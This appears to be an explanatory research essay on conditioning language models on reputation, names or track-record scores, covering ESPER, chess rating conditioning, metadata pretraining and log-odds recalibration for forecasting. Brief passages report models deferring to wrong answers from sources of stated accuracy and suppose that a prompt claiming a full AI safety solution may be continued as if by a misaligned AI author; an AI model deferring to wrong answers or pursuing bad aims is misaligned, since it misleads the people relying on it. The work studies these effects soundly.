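Paster and colleagues fix this with a method called ESPER, which conditions on the average outcome of similar runs. It groups the recorded runs by how the player acted, labels each run with its group's average reward, and trains the model on those labels. In the example with two actions, every gamble gets the label −0.4, including the 50 that earned a reward of 5, and every safe run gets 1. The highest label is now 1, and asking for it produces the safe action. No run has the label 5, so a request for 5 falls outside the training data.

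Sorting the runs is harder in a real game, because the groups must reflect the player's choices but not luck. ESPER trains a second model to predict what the game will do next. If knowing a run's group improves those predictions, the group contains information about luck, and training adjusts the sorting to remove it. The groups must also help predict the player's actions, because otherwise the sorting could remove the information about luck by putting every run in one group.

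Paster and colleagues tested this on three games of chance in which the best possible average was 1. In their gambling game, conditioning on single payoffs averaged −0.02 at best, while ESPER averaged 1.0. In a simplified version of the number puzzle 2048, the figures were 0.57 and 0.81. In Connect Four, against an opponent that sometimes neglected one column, ESPER reached 0.99. The size of that improvement is unclear because the paper gives the best result for conditioning on single payoffs as 0.8 in a table but as no more than 0.2 in the text.

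Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, proves that imitating the choices made in successful runs never lowers the success rate, provided that "success" measures what one wants. When payoffs differ in size, one can rescale them to run from 0 to 1 and treat each as the probability that the run counts as a success. A safe run then counts as a success with probability 1/3, and a gamble with an average probability of 0.1. About 77 percent of the successes are safe runs. Measured in payoffs before rescaling, a model that imitates the successes earns 0.68 on average, compared with 0.30 for the original even mix of safe runs and gambles.

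Counting only payoffs of 5 as successes does harm because only the gamble can reach that threshold. Russo shows that raising the threshold can help at first, since it makes the best choices stand out. A threshold that is too high selects choices that are poor on average but occasionally pay a lot.

### From payoffs to forecasters

An expert who is famous for one success resembles a run that paid 5. If the success was a prediction that almost nobody else made, the threshold was very high, and forecasters who overreact are the most likely to pass it. A score over all of an expert's forecasts resembles the group average, because it counts the failed forecasts too, just as the average counts the 450 gambles that lost.

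The score has to measure the forecaster's record, not a single forecast. If developers labelled each forecast in the training text with its own Brier score, a user who asked for a score of 0 would get forecasts of 0 or 100 percent, because no other forecast can score 0. The model would have learned to copy completely confident forecasts that happened to be right. Labelling each forecast with its author's average score over many other questions would avoid this.

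An average over a few dozen questions still contains some luck, and so does an average over more questions if many of them depend on the same event. But the bigger obstacle to applying the fix to chatbots is that their training text lacks most of the labels. ESPER labeled every run, whereas forecasters' scores seldom appear beside their forecasts, partly because nobody can calculate the scores until the events have happened. Newspaper columns and interviews almost never include them.

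### What happens in chess, where every game has a score

Online chess records list both players' Elo ratings, which rise with wins and fall with losses, counting every rated game. Forecasting lacks such labels. In *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024) trained a model called Allie on 91 million games, with both players' ratings placed at the start of each game.

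When Zhang and colleagues set Allie's rating to match its human opponents, Allie played at a level of 1134 against people rated about 1100, but reached only 2136 against grandmasters rated about 2500. Setting the rating to 2500 and always choosing the most probable move raised its level to 2260. Allie matched the grandmasters, at 2528, only after they added a search through possible continuations. So the rating could bring out play of roughly the right strength where the model was capable of it, but stronger play required extra calculation. A forecasting score would presumably have the same limit, since it gives the model no new information about the event.

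Other chess models respond less to a stated rating. *ChessGPT* (2023) describes a model trained on both games and ordinary text, whose moves changed very little with the rating in the prompt. The researchers suggest it may have learned one average way of playing for all ratings.

Badanin (2026), in *CHSM8*, trained a model to follow written descriptions of a playing style and also tested names. The model's preferred move matched a top player's actual move 54.7 percent of the time with no name in the prompt, 55.0 percent with another top player's name, and 56.2 percent with the player's own name. The right name did better than the wrong one for 88 of 99 players, so the name carried some information about the individual, though not much.

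Telling the same model to "play like an 800 rated player" did not make it weaker, and asking for strong play did not make it stronger. Badanin explains that the training data did not pair weak play with descriptions of it. But a prompt that described specific bad habits, bringing the queen out early and pushing random pawns, lowered the model's rating from 1794 to 1637. A chatbot might likewise respond better to a description of what good forecasters do than to a score, if its training text contains many such descriptions and few scores.

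### Training with source and quality labels

Hubinger and colleagues suggest that developers label every training document with its true date and web address, so that a prompt could specify a source known to be reliable. They add that developers should never mislabel a document, because the model might then learn to expect false labels.

Several research teams trained models with labels of this kind in 2025, mainly to make training more efficient. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) uses web addresses, partly because they take no extra work to collect. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), a model trained with web addresses needed 60 billion tokens of text to match the test results of one trained without them on 100 billion. Labels for a document's topic or educational quality made no noticeable difference. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that fine-grained quality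 scores did speed up training, so the labels in *URLs Help, Topics Guide* may have been too coarse.

*When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) reports that labels can also make a model worse at some tasks, because it becomes less able to work out from a short passage what sort of document it is continuing. This matters for chatbots because their users rarely supply a label.

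*Beyond URLs* left the label empty during testing, so its results show that labels helped the models learn, but not whether asking for a high score produces accurate answers. A quality score also rates the document rather than its author's record, so a clear, well-organised article full of wrong predictions could get a high score.

The closest equivalent to Allie would be a model trained on forecasts, each labeled with its author's average score up to that date. Such a model could learn how forecasts by people with good scores differ from the rest. It would need many scored forecasts, and most existing ones come from tournaments, whose questions differ from what people usually ask an expert.

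### When a stated score reads as a boast

With today's chatbots, a user can only write the score into the prompt, where, like any praise of a forecaster, it may be unearned. Suppose that 20 percent of the pages claiming a certain score come from forecasters who are right 70 percent of the time, and the rest come from forecasters who are right 55 percent of the time. A perfect predictor that could not tell them apart would produce answers with an expected hit rate of

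$$0.2 \times 0.7 + 0.8 \times 0.55 = 0.58.$$

A more impressive claim could make the model's answers worse. Almost nobody earns a Brier score of 0.01 on difficult questions, so a page that reports one is more likely to be a joke, a mistake or an advertisement. Adding evidence such as a full table of forecasts and outcomes should help, since fewer people would bother to fake that. The "impressive track record" prompt in the study of forecasting assistants included no such evidence.

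Experiments on how models treat a source's stated accuracy are also discouraging. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) gave two small models, Qwen and Gemma, questions with four options and a hint from a predictor whose accuracy the prompt stated. If a model starts by giving the suggested answer a 25 percent chance, it should end at 5 percent when the predictor is right 5 percent of the time and at 95 percent when it is right 95 percent of the time. The shifts measured between these two conditions were much smaller, enough to raise a 5 percent chance to only about 18 percent in Qwen and 7 percent in Gemma. Both models even moved towards the suggested answer when the prompt said that the predictor was never right.

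*When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) reports larger differences between models. In its tests, a source described as right 20, 50 or 90 percent of the time suggested a wrong answer. As the stated accuracy rose from 20 to 90 percent, the paper's measure of how often the model gave in rose from 1.3 to 58.6 percent for a Gemma model and from 2.6 to 20.3 percent for a Claude model. The measure barely changed for a GPT model (7.4 to 9.6 percent) or a Qwen model (27.3 to 25.9 percent).

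In these experiments, models had to weigh somebody else's answer rather than answer as that person. The results still suggest that a user shouldn't assume a number in the prompt has the effect it ought to have.

### Recalibrating the answers

If the main fault of a persona is overconfidence, one can correct its probabilities afterwards and leave the prompt alone. This is called recalibration. A common method uses log-odds, the logarithm of the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. Multiplying the log-odds by a factor *c* between 0 and 1 pulls every probability towards 50 percent:

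$$\ln\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{1-p_{\text{new}}} = c\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

For the persona that always states 83 percent, the odds are 0.83/0.17, or about 4.9 to 1, and their natural logarithm is 1.59. Halving this gives 0.79, which corresponds to odds of 2.2 to 1 and a probability of about 69 percent. The same calculation changes 95 percent to 81 percent and 17 percent to 31 percent, and it leaves 50 percent unchanged.

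Halving is only an example, and the right factor depends on how overconfident the persona is. If 69 percent of its answers are correct, halving removes the overconfidence exactly. If 55 percent are correct, halving improves the average Brier score from 0.326 to 0.267, which is still worse than the 0.25 from always saying 50 percent, and the right factor is about one eighth. If 83 percent are correct, halving worsens the score from 0.141 to 0.161.

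Finding the factor requires collecting the persona's answers to questions with known outcomes, without letting the model see those outcomes. Even with 100 questions, the measured hit rate has a standard error of almost 5 percentage points. A factor that works for elections may also fail for chemistry.

Recalibration cannot make the answers more accurate. It never moves a probability across 50 percent, so a persona that picked the right side 55 percent of the time will still do so. It also keeps the forecasts in the same order. In the formula for the Brier score, recalibration can remove the penalty (*p* − *h*)² but leaves *h*(1 − *h*) unchanged. Asking a model for its confidence separately from its answers, as in the exam experiments, has the same limitation.

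### Predicting a renowned AI safety researcher

Hubinger and colleagues use AI safety research as their main example of work that a predictor could do. Someone following their proposal might ask for the answer of a renowned safety researcher, who may be famous for an argument about systems that nobody has built yet. Other researchers can judge how good the argument is, but there is no outcome to score it against.

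The paper includes a small test of a respected organisation's name. When the researchers gave GPT-3.5 the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", it wrote that there was no single solution. They then put "ARC Technical Report" before the title, referring to the Alignment Research Center, a well-known safety group. The model now wrote that the report "presents a full solution" and described in general terms what it would cover. The researchers tried each prompt only once, but the result fits the worry about reputation. Adding the name changed the claim in the text, but as the researchers point out, this does not show that the model was making its best attempt at a solution.

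A score would be a better condition than a name if one existed. Researchers could build records by predicting the results of planned experiments, such as whether a training method will reduce a particular bad behaviour by half. These records would stay short for a long time, so some researchers would have excellent ones by luck. Even a long record might not show who can judge a plan for controlling systems far more capable than today's. Recalibration also needs outcomes, so it has the same problem.

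Asking for an extraordinary result can also make the named expert a less likely author. Hubinger and colleagues note that an exceptionally strong chess game from 1990 probably came from exceptional human players, while one from 2022 almost certainly came from a computer. If a prompt implies that somebody has solved the whole problem of AI safety, the most likely author may be an AI system, possibly one with bad aims, rather than the researcher the prompt names.

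For now, it seems sensible to treat anything a model writes under such a researcher's name as a proposal with no name attached. Other people can check its proofs and run the experiments it suggests without knowing whose name was in the prompt.

### An experiment with four prompts

Researchers could test whether a score works better than a name by extending the comparison proposed earlier for forecasts and asking a model the same questions under four prompts.

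| Prompt | What it adds |
|---|---|
| No persona | Nothing |
| Name | An instruction to answer as a particular famous forecaster |
| Name with complete record | The same instruction, with all the forecaster's past predictions, their outcomes and the average Brier score |
| Unnamed scored forecaster | The same record and score, without the name |

Chess researchers already use a version of the last prompt. *UniMaia* (2026) prompts its model about "an anonymous white player" with a stated rating. In forecasting, removing the name may not be enough, since a model could recognise a famous person from their predictions. The researchers could leave the most recognisable predictions out of both records, or give the scores to invented people. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026), for example, gives fictional informants identical records, so differences in their reputations cannot affect the result.

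The experiment would reveal more if it included several forecasters whose records are much worse than their reputations, because the name and the score should have similar effects when reputation and record are equally good. If the argument about reputation is right, these forecasters' names alone should raise the model's stated confidence, and adding their complete records should lower it again.

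The researchers should also run the last two prompts with records altered to show more misses and a worse score. If the forecasts stay the same, the model isn't using the score. That is a real possibility, since Qwen's and Gemma's answers changed little in response to a source's stated accuracy.

Effects on confidence would be fairly easy to detect. If the change in stated confidence between two prompts has a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points across questions, 100 unrelated questions would give the average change a standard error of about 1 point. Detecting differences in accuracy could again take several hundred questions.

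Finally, the researchers could use half the questions to find a recalibration factor for each prompt, apply it to the other half, and compare Brier scores there. This would largely remove the advantage of a prompt that only makes the model more cautious. If the record still gave better scores than no persona, it would have improved the forecasts in a way that recalibration can't. If all four prompts scored about the same, a user could leave out both the name and the record, and recalibrate the model's ordinary answers instead.
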